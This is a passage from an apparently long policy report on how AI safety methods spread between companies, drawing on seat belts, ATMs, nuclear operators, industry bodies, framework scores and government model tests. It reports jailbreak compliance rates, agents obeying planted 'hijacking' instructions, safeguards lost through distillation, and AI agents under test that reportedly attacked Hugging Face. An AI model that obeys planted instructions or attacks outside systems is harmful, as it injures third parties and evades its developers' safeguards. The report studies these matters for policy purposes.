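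The timing is also less clear than the popular account suggests. *Nils Bohlin*, a biography from the Lemelson-MIT invention programme, says that Volvo at first fitted the belts only in cars for its home market. It mentions Volvo's decision to make the design free together with the fact that all Volvos had front belts by 1963. Even Volvo, which owned the design, therefore took about four years to put it in all its cars.

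Volvo's figure of a million lives saved is plausible for the belt itself, but Volvo Cars credits it to the decision to waive the patent. Testing that claim would require knowing how many carmakers would have refused to pay a royalty, and for how long. The US patent would have expired in 1979 anyway, because US patents then lasted 17 years from the grant date. The free licence can only have saved people who would otherwise have gone without a belt until the patent expired or their carmaker agreed to pay.

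As the title of the German patent office's history suggests, carmakers and drivers were slow to accept the seat belt. Letting carmakers use the design for free therefore didn't guarantee quick adoption, although a royalty might have slowed it further. The history doesn't show whether a more concentrated car market would have adopted the belt sooner.

An AI company that publishes a safety method may gain a reputation for safety, as Volvo did, but the benefit is probably smaller if the method protects outsiders rather than customers. Safety methods are also harder to copy in AI. A competent carmaker could copy Volvo's seat belt using the patent drawings and a car it had bought, but a rival AI developer may need more than a published paper to reproduce a method.

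### Cash machines in local markets

The car cases each concern a single industry, so they cannot show what would have happened with more or fewer companies. Banking offers a better comparison because US banks competed in many local markets with different levels of concentration. *The Determinants of Technology Adoption* (Hannan and McDowell, 1984) examines whether concentration made these banks more likely to adopt automatic teller machines (ATMs), using data on which banks adopted them and when.

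The study used failure-time estimation, which engineers also use to study how long parts last. It estimates the probability that a bank will adopt in a given period if it has not already done so. If 10 of 100 banks adopt in the first year and 18 of the remaining 90 in the second, this probability rises from 10 to 20 percent. The method can also include banks that had not adopted when the data ended, without requiring a guess about when they would.

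Hannan and McDowell found that larger banks were more likely to adopt cash machines at any given time, and that banks in more concentrated local markets were too, after allowing for size and other characteristics. Regulation also affected the decision. A moderate difference in the yearly probability of adoption can add up. If banks adopt at 10 percent a year in one hypothetical market and 15 percent in another, 41 percent and 56 percent respectively will have machines after five years.

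There are at least two possible explanations for the effect of concentration. The first is that a bank with few rivals may keep more of the profit from a new machine, as Schumpeter's argument suggests. The second is that customers value a cash machine more if their bank has others nearby, and a bank with a large share of the local market captures more of that benefit. The second explanation would not apply to most safety methods, which don't become more useful to a customer as the company installs more of them.

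Later research suggests that concentration matters mainly when a technology is starting to spread. *Behind the Diffusion Curve*, another analysis of cash machines, finds that concentration made adoption more likely only when a small proportion of the banks in a market already had the machines. Banks also became more likely to adopt as more of their neighbours did. Hannan and McDowell (1987) also found that a bank was more likely to adopt after its rivals had. Market power may therefore help to produce the first adopter, and the others may then adopt for fear of falling behind.

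Other studies contradict the original result. Escuer and colleagues (1991) found that Spanish banks adopted cash machines fastest at an intermediate level of concentration, a pattern similar to the inverted U that Aghion and his co-authors found for patents. Akhavein and colleagues (2005) found that concentration made little difference to the adoption of automated scoring for small-business loans. The effect of concentration varies too much across countries and technologies to predict what would happen in AI.

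Adopting a technology can also change market concentration. Hannan and McDowell (1990), in *The Impact of Technology Adoption on Market Structure*, found that banks had some success using automated teller machines to win customers from competitors. Local concentration rose when large banks adopted the machines and tended to fall when small ones did. A researcher who compared markets after the machines had spread could therefore mistake concentration that resulted from adoption for a cause of it.

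The finding about size probably applies to AI, because a large developer can also spread the fixed cost of a new method over more customers. The finding about rivals may apply to methods that win customers, but less so to those that prevent rare catastrophes. Banks could buy cash machines from manufacturers, so a leading bank could not keep the technology to itself. The studies measure adoption when access is easy, but other developers do not yet have easy access to a safety method that exists only inside one AI company.

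### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. On the recommendation of a panel set up by President Jimmy Carter, the industry formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December to set standards and spread good practice among plants. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the operators recognised that each one's actions affected all the others. The report counts 27 INPO members.

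INPO evaluates each US nuclear plant every two years, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Its teams include people from other operators, who can see how the plant works and take ideas back to their own. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, members help develop the standards, but INPO makes the final decision. Its reports are confidential, but if a plant does not improve, INPO can take the matter to the company's board. Its pressure can lead to a shutdown or the replacement of executives.

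Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and it gained more authority only after a review by senior executives. Voluntary membership and a shared fear of accidents were evidently not enough to make every company comply.

Insurance gave members a further reason to cooperate. According to the CSIS slides, a plant's INPO rating affects its insurance costs. Devanney, a blogger scornful of the federal regulator, argues that the Price-Anderson Act made plant owners insure each other. Under this law, every reactor owner must contribute if an accident at any plant causes damage beyond that plant's own cover. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance, so membership is voluntary mainly in theory.

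Mutual insurance legally obliges companies to share accident losses. In the equal-loss example from the previous section, a company with 26 equal rivals would gain about $7.4 million a year from helping one of them adopt a better method. This would not justify spending $40 million, but it would easily cover the cost of lending an expert. Reliabilityweb describes a manager from the operator Exelon who spent a week advising a plant owned by Entergy, a competitor, with his superiors' support.

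When INPO began, most American utilities were regulated monopolies with their own territories, so an operator could help another plant run better without losing customers to it. The Exelon visit shows that help can continue between competitors, though a single visit is little evidence of how often it does.

The industry's safety record is good, but it is hard to say how much INPO contributed. In March 2009 an industry witness told the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee that radiation from US commercial nuclear plants had injured no member of the public in over 50 years. About 20 of those years came before INPO existed, and they include the Three Mile Island accident. Government regulation also became stricter after the accident. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no similar American plants outside it to compare.

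After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered recommending a body like INPO for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO has always worked alongside a government agency that licenses plants and can close them.

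AI developers share the nuclear operators' fear that one company's accident will bring restrictions on everyone. But they compete for the same customers, and a visiting reviewer could learn something worth far more to a rival than a reactor operator's maintenance routine. No law makes AI developers pay for each other's accidents, as the Price-Anderson Act does for reactor operators. A review every two years would also miss several generations of models, so an AI version of INPO would have to inspect more often, and competitors would see more of each other's unreleased work.

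## How safety methods pass from one AI company to another

Safety methods pass from one AI company to another through published papers, downloadable code and models, staff who change employers, and industry bodies. Each of these channels conveys only some parts of a method. AI companies have no equivalent of the inspection teams that spread good practice among nuclear plants.

### Five methods and how long they took

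Reinforcement learning from human feedback has the longest history. People compare two outputs from a model, and a second model learns to predict which one they prefer. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. If outputs A and B have scores a and b, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). If a is 2 and b is 1, that chance is 73 percent.

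*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, published in June 2017, described a way to train AI systems using human judgments of their behavior, and used about 900 judgments to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Paul Christiano and his co-authors worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, so two rivals had the method from the start. In April 2022, nearly five years later, Anthropic reported using it to train an assistant. Much of that gap reflects the state of language models, since OpenAI itself first applied the method to them in September 2019. Anthropic also did not have to learn the method from the paper, because two of its co-founders, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, had helped write it.

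In December 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method that replaces many of the human judgments used in training. A model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles, and then uses the principles to choose between pairs of answers. Google's December 2023 technical report on its first Gemini models describes a recipe "loosely inspired" by this work that uses Google's own content policies as the principles.

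Classifiers are separate models that read a request or an answer and flag dangerous content. OpenAI described its moderation classifier in August 2022, and Meta released Llama Guard, which checks both requests and answers, in December 2023. Websites had long filtered comments in a similar way, so Meta may have drawn little on OpenAI's work.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published in December 2024, trains a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. In May 2025, Amazon researchers published a way to produce training data for this kind of reasoning and tested it on open-weight models. Their work shows that the method has been used in research, but not that a rival has put it into a product.

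The fifth method, the sparse autoencoder, helps researchers inspect a model by splitting its internal activity into many features. Only a few features are active at once, and many match concepts that people recognise. Anthropic published an influential demonstration in October 2023, a few weeks after a team of independent researchers published similar work. Google DeepMind published an improved version in April 2024. Neel Nanda, who led its interpretability team, had previously worked at Anthropic.

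| Method | First description by an AI company | Early documented use by another | Lag | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | June 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind | April 2022, Anthropic | 58 months | Paper and staff |
| AI feedback against written principles | December 2022, Anthropic | December 2023, Google | 12 months | Paper |
| Classifiers on inputs and outputs | August 2022, OpenAI | December 2023, Meta | 16 months | Unclear, possibly independent |
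| Reasoning over a safety policy | December 2024, OpenAI | May 2025, Amazon, in research; use in a rival's product not documented | 5 months | Paper |
| Sparse autoencoders | October 2023, Anthropic | April 2024, Google DeepMind | 6 months | Papers and staff |

A company may use a method long before it reports doing so, or never report it, so the true lags could be shorter. The sample also favours methods that spread, because a method used only by its inventor would probably not be famous enough to appear in the table.

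Even so, the lags look long compared with how quickly capabilities spread. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber capability by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. Two of the five methods reached researchers at another large developer within that time, but neither case shows that the developer used the method in a product.

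All five methods also came from the same three companies. This limits what the table can show about concentration, because nobody can observe how fast the methods would have spread from a larger group of developers.

### What papers and released models leave out

The formula for learning from human feedback fits on one line, but a company that copies it still needs human judgments to train on. When Meta released its Llama 2 models in July 2023, it reported collecting more than a million human comparisons of model responses to train them. Meta let anyone download the trained models and published a description of how it made them, but it did not release the comparisons. Anthropic had released a smaller set of its own comparisons in 2022, so companies can share such data.

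Papers on classifiers often omit the threshold, the score above which the company blocks an answer. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests. Anthropic reported in January 2025 that classifiers meant to block dangerous weapons advice raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A rival with different customers would have to find its own threshold by testing on its own traffic.

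Companies trying to copy a safety method that relies on a model's reasoning lack the reasoning itself. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its o1 model from users in 2024, citing competitive advantage as one reason. A rival could therefore read how OpenAI's deliberative alignment method worked but see only a few examples of the reasoning it produced.

Released models can fill some of these gaps. A company that downloads Llama Guard gets a trained classifier and doesn't need the examples that Meta used to train it. In July 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. Training them took about 15 percent as much computing as training the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Few outside groups could have paid for that, but the release let all of them use the result. Market concentration can help because a large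 developer can afford to build a tool that everyone uses. It also makes the supply of such tools depend on a few companies' willingness to give them away.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can transfer a model's abilities to an open-weight model without the classifiers that run on the original developer's servers. A Just Security article adds that the safeguards built into the original model do not reliably survive distillation either, and that users can cheaply remove an open-weight model's training to refuse. The people who wrote the article helped develop a bill that would let companies cooperate against distillation, so they have a stake in the argument, but the technical point does not depend on the bill.

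### Who publishes safety research

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted the papers on safe development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, kept papers that a company had posted or whose first author worked there, and used titles and abstracts to sort them by topic. Of the 80 papers they found, 31 were on human feedback, 19 on interpretability and only nine on safety evaluations. None were on controlling a model that its developer does not trust, though outside researchers were already working on that.

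The mix fits companies' incentives to share. Human feedback also makes chatbots more useful, and interpretability papers give little help to attackers. Delaney and colleagues note that some work on resisting attacks is safer unpublished, because attackers could use it to get round the defence. A company may also keep a safety result private because it would improve a rival's product, or because nobody wants to write the paper. The count therefore measures what companies publish and is a poor guide to how much research they do.

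A later count covers more institutions and a broader subject. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by authors at five companies and six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, including work on products already in use. The companies produced 383 of these and the universities 795.

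The companies have more influence than these numbers suggest. Strauss and colleagues also counted citations, dividing each paper between institutions by their share of its authors. Across generative AI, the companies' 1,527 papers had 119,845 citations, about 78 per paper, while the universities' 3,578 papers had 78,858, about 22 per paper. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the six universities. But researchers cite papers for many reasons, and a citation doesn't show that a company adopted the paper's methods.

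Google DeepMind had 69,453 citations for generative AI, 58 percent of the five companies' total. When citations are this concentrated, a change in one company's publication rules can affect much of what everyone else reads.

### Research that companies hold back

The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that DeepMind had made its vetting stricter and publication harder, based on accounts from seven current and former DeepMind scientists. An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and says researchers often had to convince several colleagues before they could publish.

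DeepMind also held back research that showed Google's models performing poorly or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. All three outlets relay the same newspaper report, which relies on unnamed scientists, so they count as one piece of evidence.

These accounts don't show that the embargo covers safety methods in particular. The closest example is research on a rival's weaknesses, which the rival could use to fix them. If DeepMind applied a six-month delay to a safety method, open-weight models might reach the relevant capability before the paper appeared.

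Rivalry explains the tighter limits on publishing research better than the number of companies does. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, when it had few serious competitors in the field. One DeepMind researcher told a newspaper that they could not imagine releasing such papers now. DeepMind tightened its publication rules after ChatGPT made investors worry that Google had lost its lead.

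### Researchers who change employer

A researcher who moves to a rival company has to leave documents, data and code behind, but still brings knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and how to tell a good training example from a bad one. Three of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper on human feedback were at Anthropic by the middle of 2024. Jan Leike, the last of the three to join, came in May 2024 after working at DeepMind and then leading safety research at OpenAI.

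California voids almost all non-compete clauses, which stop people from working for a competitor after they leave, so Leike could start at a rival in the month he resigned. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. The California rule dates from 1872, and since 2024 the state has also voided clauses that employees signed elsewhere.

DeepMind is based in London, and English courts enforce a non-compete clause if it goes no further than necessary to protect a legitimate business interest. Some DeepMind employees have to wait up to a year before joining a rival and are paid while they wait, according to heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*. Two former employees said six months was common, and senior researchers reportedly had to wait a year. Google defends the terms as standard, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About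 Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025).

A long notice period also delays a researcher's move to a new employer. The researcher remains an employee during this time, and the company can tell them to stay at home on full pay, which British employers call garden leave. If a contract requires three months' notice followed by a six-month non-compete, and does not deduct one from the other, the researcher can start the new job nine months after resigning. Their general skills will still be useful, but their knowledge of how to protect the newest model may not be by then.

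Evidence from another industry suggests that non-compete clauses reduce movement between employers. Michigan banned non-competes until 1985, when its legislature seems to have repealed the ban by accident. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming compared inventors in Michigan with inventors in states whose rules had not changed. Michigan's inventors became less likely to change employer, and the effect was stronger for those who specialised in a narrow technical field, as AI safety researchers often do.

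When only a few companies train frontier models, a researcher who wants to keep working on them has few possible employers, and knowledge tends to circulate among those companies. Small companies also struggle to match their pay. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a report that Meta hired one of Apple's AI researchers with a package worth over $200 million. Few people are offered that much, but the same companies compete for safety specialists. A ban on non-competes speeds the spread of knowledge among the leading companies, but it may help a small company mainly when a researcher leaves to found one.

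### The Frontier Model Forum

Companies can also exchange information without staff moving between them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit organisation, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta are also members, bringing the total to six, its director told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026). SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, is not a member, and neither is any startup or smaller company, according to Just Security. The OECD counts 47 companies developing language models, so the forum includes about one in eight.

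The Frontier Model Forum's entry conditions favour large companies. According to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), a member must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It also needs a record of safety work and a clear intention to contribute.

In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out:

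- Vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone defeat a model's safeguards, such as a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its training to refuse.
- Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate a model, including information about who is behind them.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon.

Most of this information describes problems, and safety methods are not among the three categories. If one member finds a jailbreak that works on every member's models, the agreement lets it warn the other five, but each may still have to develop its own fix.

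Before the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum had arranged for researchers at other member companies to hear about jailbreaks Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's reports on misuse. Since the agreement, members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols", according to the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026. They have also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance on how models should answer questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. This guidance is closer to a safety method than a list of jailbreaks.

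The update does not disclose how many items members shared, which members supplied them, or whether anyone changed a product as a result. Felstead had already noted in 2025 that few details of the mechanism were public. The evidence therefore shows that members use the channel, but not how much it improves safety.

Antitrust law limits what members will discuss. According to Just Security, Meserole testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. In May 2026, more than a year after the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) was still calling for clearer legal frameworks and protections for sharing.

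Some of the Forum's work reaches outsiders. It publishes reports on testing and safety frameworks, and it supports research through the AI Safety Fund, which awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and over $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grant paid for a set of 322 questions that tests whether models can help with laboratory work on viruses. The developers have made the questions available to academics and regulators as well as companies.

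The most sensitive material stays within the Forum. In March 2025 the Forum proposed dividing biological safety test results into those for the public, those for trusted experts and those a company should keep private. A small company outside the trusted group would see only the public results. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, but will start with other frontier developers.

The Forum fits the earlier prediction that a small group of large companies will prefer sharing information privately to publishing it. Each of its six members can hope to receive something in return for what it shares. A group of 47 would spread a warning further, but would find it harder to keep a jailbreak secret or to stop members from taking information without contributing any.

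### Other industry bodies

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning another organisation, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hope to launch it by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Mandatory standards could spread a practice further than voluntary sharing does, but the three companies have not decided how to enforce them.

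Smaller competitors worry about who would write the rules. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Cohere sells competing models, so it would gain from looser rules, but it would also have to follow standards designed around companies many times its size.

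Another group, with different members, already shares tools more openly. In July 2026, Nvidia and 36 other organisations launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to build and share open-source security tools for AI (Raj, *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the founders. Microsoft belongs to both the alliance and the Forum, so it could share general lessons between them, though the Forum's confidentiality rules limit what it can pass on.

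Nvidia justified the alliance by pointing to a case in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open models. According to Nvidia, closed AI tools could not tell the defenders from the attackers and blocked Hugging Face's analysis of the attack, so the company used an open-weight Chinese model to examine more than 17,000 of the agents' actions. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. But the case shows that a safeguard designed to stop attackers can hinder a smaller company's defence.

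### What a small company still lacks

A small company can read the same papers as a large one, but it has to spread the cost of using them over fewer customers. At a hypothetical price of $2 each, a million human comparisons, roughly the number Meta collected, would cost $2 million. That is 0.02 percent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, and 20 percent for one that earns $10 million. Computing adds to the cost when a method must be applied to every new model, as sparse autoencoders must be.

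The cost of running a safeguard falls more evenly on large and small companies. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to answer a request, a proportion that is the same for a company of any size, and Anthropic has since described a version that needs much less computing. But before the company relied on the classifiers, outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break an early version. That testing costs about as much for a product with a thousand users as for one with a hundred million.

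Small companies may find a shortage of staff harder to overcome than a shortage of money. The Amazon researchers who worked on reasoning over safety policies said the main difficulty was producing good training examples, and someone has to judge whether the examples are right. Judging examples about biological weapons takes a specialist, whom a small company is unlikely to employ. It may also lack lawyers who can approve exchanging information with a competitor.

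Some methods don't need these resources. Delaney and colleagues point out that researchers can improve interpretability techniques without the largest models, and a company that downloads a classifier avoids most of the cost of building one. Felstead suggests that large developers could also share computing power for safety work. Methods that depend on private data or constant testing against new attacks are the hardest for other companies to adopt.

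Many small companies pay to use a large developer's model in their products instead of training their own. They benefit from whatever safety training the developer has given it. But Strauss and colleagues warn that many of the protections in a product such as ChatGPT may be missing when another company connects to the underlying model directly. The small company then has to add its own protections. Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how many companies do so or how well those protections work.

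## How far safety practices differ between AI companies

Some published safety practices are still rare. Any company can copy the rules in a competitor's published safety framework, so comparing frameworks roughly measures how far these practices have failed to spread. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one.

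### Scoring the frameworks

The researchers, from an organisation called SaferAI, took 65 criteria from the risk management of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped these into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the company's decisions about them. A framework scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on each criterion, and a company that only says it "may" do something scores lower than one that promises to. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati technology company that came third, so G42's scores deserve some caution.

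Anthropic scored highest overall at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33. The median was 18, and Cohere scored lowest at 8. These scores compare young companies with an ideal taken from much older industries, so by themselves they are of little use for measuring how safety practices spread. The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it matched the best practice of any rated company on every criterion. It is more useful because it counts only what some AI company has already put in writing.

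Three of the governance scores for Anthropic and G42 are given here as an example. The averages below weight all criteria equally, whereas Stelling and colleagues gave more weight to criteria they thought more important.

| Criterion | Anthropic | G42 | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Management risk committee | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Protected ways for staff to report concerns | 90% | 90% | 90% |
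| Average | 55% | 68% | 85% |

Anthropic could reach the ceiling by setting up a committee like G42's, and G42 could do so by appointing an officer like Anthropic's. Neither company can learn anything from the other about protecting staff who report concerns.

Across all twelve companies and 65 criteria, the ceiling is 54 percent, three times the median. The gap varies a good deal between dimensions:

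| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 |

Stelling and colleagues suggest that the problem in governance is getting companies to adopt existing practices. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal audits for decades, but only a few AI companies have copied them. Risk analysis may instead need new methods, because even the best frameworks are weak. No company states what probability of severe harm it would accept, and none sets a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Companies differ less in risk analysis than in governance, partly because there is little for them to copy.

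The five frontier companies do not consistently lead on governance. Anthropic scored 49 percent and OpenAI 35, ahead of Microsoft with 25 and Amazon with 21, but the other three frontier companies, xAI (16), Meta (15) and Google DeepMind (12), were below the median. Across all four dimensions, the five frontier companies averaged 25 percent, compared with 15 for the other seven companies.

Companies outside the frontier five have the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Amazon, for example, leads on protecting models from theft, partly because it names the encryption standards it uses. The leading developers may therefore have something to learn from the others. Stelling and colleagues also consider the possibility that companies with weaker models promise more because they face less pressure to keep their promises.

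### What the gap can show about diffusion

A gap between the median and the ceiling shows that at least one company has made a written commitment that most others have not, but it doesn't show that the company keeps it. xAI promised to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A company may also have stricter internal rules than it publishes. The scores don't measure quality either, so a company gets credit for setting a threshold even if it is too high to catch anything.

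The number of companies also affects the gap. Suppose each company independently has a 10 percent chance of scoring 90 on a criterion and otherwise scores 0. The expected average is 9 however many companies there are, but the expected ceiling is about 24 with three companies and 65 with twelve. A less concentrated industry would therefore appear to have a worse diffusion problem even if its companies copied each other just as much. This means the 36-point overall gap cannot be compared directly with the gap in an industry with a different number of companies.

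The gap can also shrink when a leading company weakens its practices. If Anthropic cut its risk officer's role until that role's score fell to 25 percent, the ceiling in the two-company example would fall from 85 to 68. G42 would then reach the ceiling without adopting anything new. This matters for the real figures because the study scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since replaced.

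### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, ranks companies on their conduct as well as their promises. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. They used public documents, test results and a company survey, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the Institute averaged their grades on a scale where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

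| Company | Score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

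Five companies appear in both rankings, in almost the same order. The exception is Meta, whose framework scored one point higher than Google DeepMind's, although the Index puts Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that their study counts only firm commitments in a framework, while broader rankings also credit published research and model cards.

Anthropic has the best or joint best grade in all six domains of the Future of Life Institute's Index. A peer ceiling calculated from those grades would therefore be no higher than Anthropic's own results. In the framework study, the ceiling is 20 points above Anthropic's score because the study's finer criteria cover specific practices that Anthropic lacks. Estimates of how much a leader could still learn from its peers therefore depend on how finely researchers divide the subject.

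The experts' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much they disagreed. The Institute also wants stricter control of AI and sets demanding standards to match. No company got better than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very advanced systems. As with risk analysis in the framework study, even the highest-scoring companies did poorly, so the others have little to adopt from them.

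### Government tests of open-weight models

Frameworks and expert grades are indirect evidence of what a model will do, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models directly. In September 2025 it reported on three models from DeepSeek and four from OpenAI and Anthropic. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also about 12 times as likely as those built on the US models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task, an attack called hijacking.

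One of the American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is open-weight like DeepSeek's, but NIST's announcement has no separate figures for it. Such figures would help show whether the difference is between Chinese and American developers or between open and closed models.

CAISI's next detailed comparison of safeguards, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), had more mixed results. It examined what was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. The model refused most of 30 clearly malicious cybersecurity requests, which testers sent both plainly and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten longer tasks where it had to build a working attack on software and was given no openly malicious reason. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did, though less often than other Chinese models. Public hijacking attacks never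 succeeded against it.

The setup favoured the American models. CAISI reached them through cloud services, with their developers' input and output classifiers switched on. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without adding classifiers. This is a fair test of what a malicious user could get from each, because anyone can run GLM-5.2 this way. But because only the American models had classifiers, the comparison cannot show that Z.ai is worse than American companies at training models to refuse.

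The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found a similar weakness. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It scored 32 percent on a benchmark of 41 software flaws, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. It also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The testers had switched off the American models' classifiers to measure their full abilities, so these results do not compare safeguards.

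These developers gained capabilities fairly quickly. GLM-5.2 roughly matched the overall ability of an American model released six months earlier and the cyber ability of one released four months earlier. CAISI (2026) estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the frontier. Safeguards against building cyberattacks had not developed as quickly in either GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

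The public record of such tests is incomplete. In Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI*, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the government kept the results internal for months. A weakness described in a late report may no longer exist in the developer's current model.

### How safety frameworks spread

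Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. Its commitments were conditional. For example, if a model could give serious help with making a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards, or pause if it could not do so in time. The company hoped that competitors would introduce similar policies.

Anthropic (2026) claims that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks "within a few months" of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it published in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, eight months after it. Most of the methods in the previous section took longer to reach a rival's product.

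Governments then encouraged wider adoption. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs that month, and xAI published a draft, which it completed in August. Stelling and colleagues found that twelve companies had kept the promise and six had not, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Alibaba and DeepSeek had never made the promise. According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek still had no published framework by July 2026. The institute also urged Mistral to publish a full one.

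It is harder to say how much other companies copied from Anthropic, which has an interest in taking the credit. Most of the frameworks cover two to four similar kinds of risk, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and link capability thresholds to safeguards. But the Seoul commitments also asked for thresholds and safeguards, so companies could have adopted the same structure by following those commitments.

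Companies adopted the structure of safety frameworks more widely than the roles and audits meant to enforce it. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 percent for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. But the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and seven companies had no internal audit of their AI risk management. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that several governments have since used these frameworks as a basis for law.

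### Weaker terms spread too

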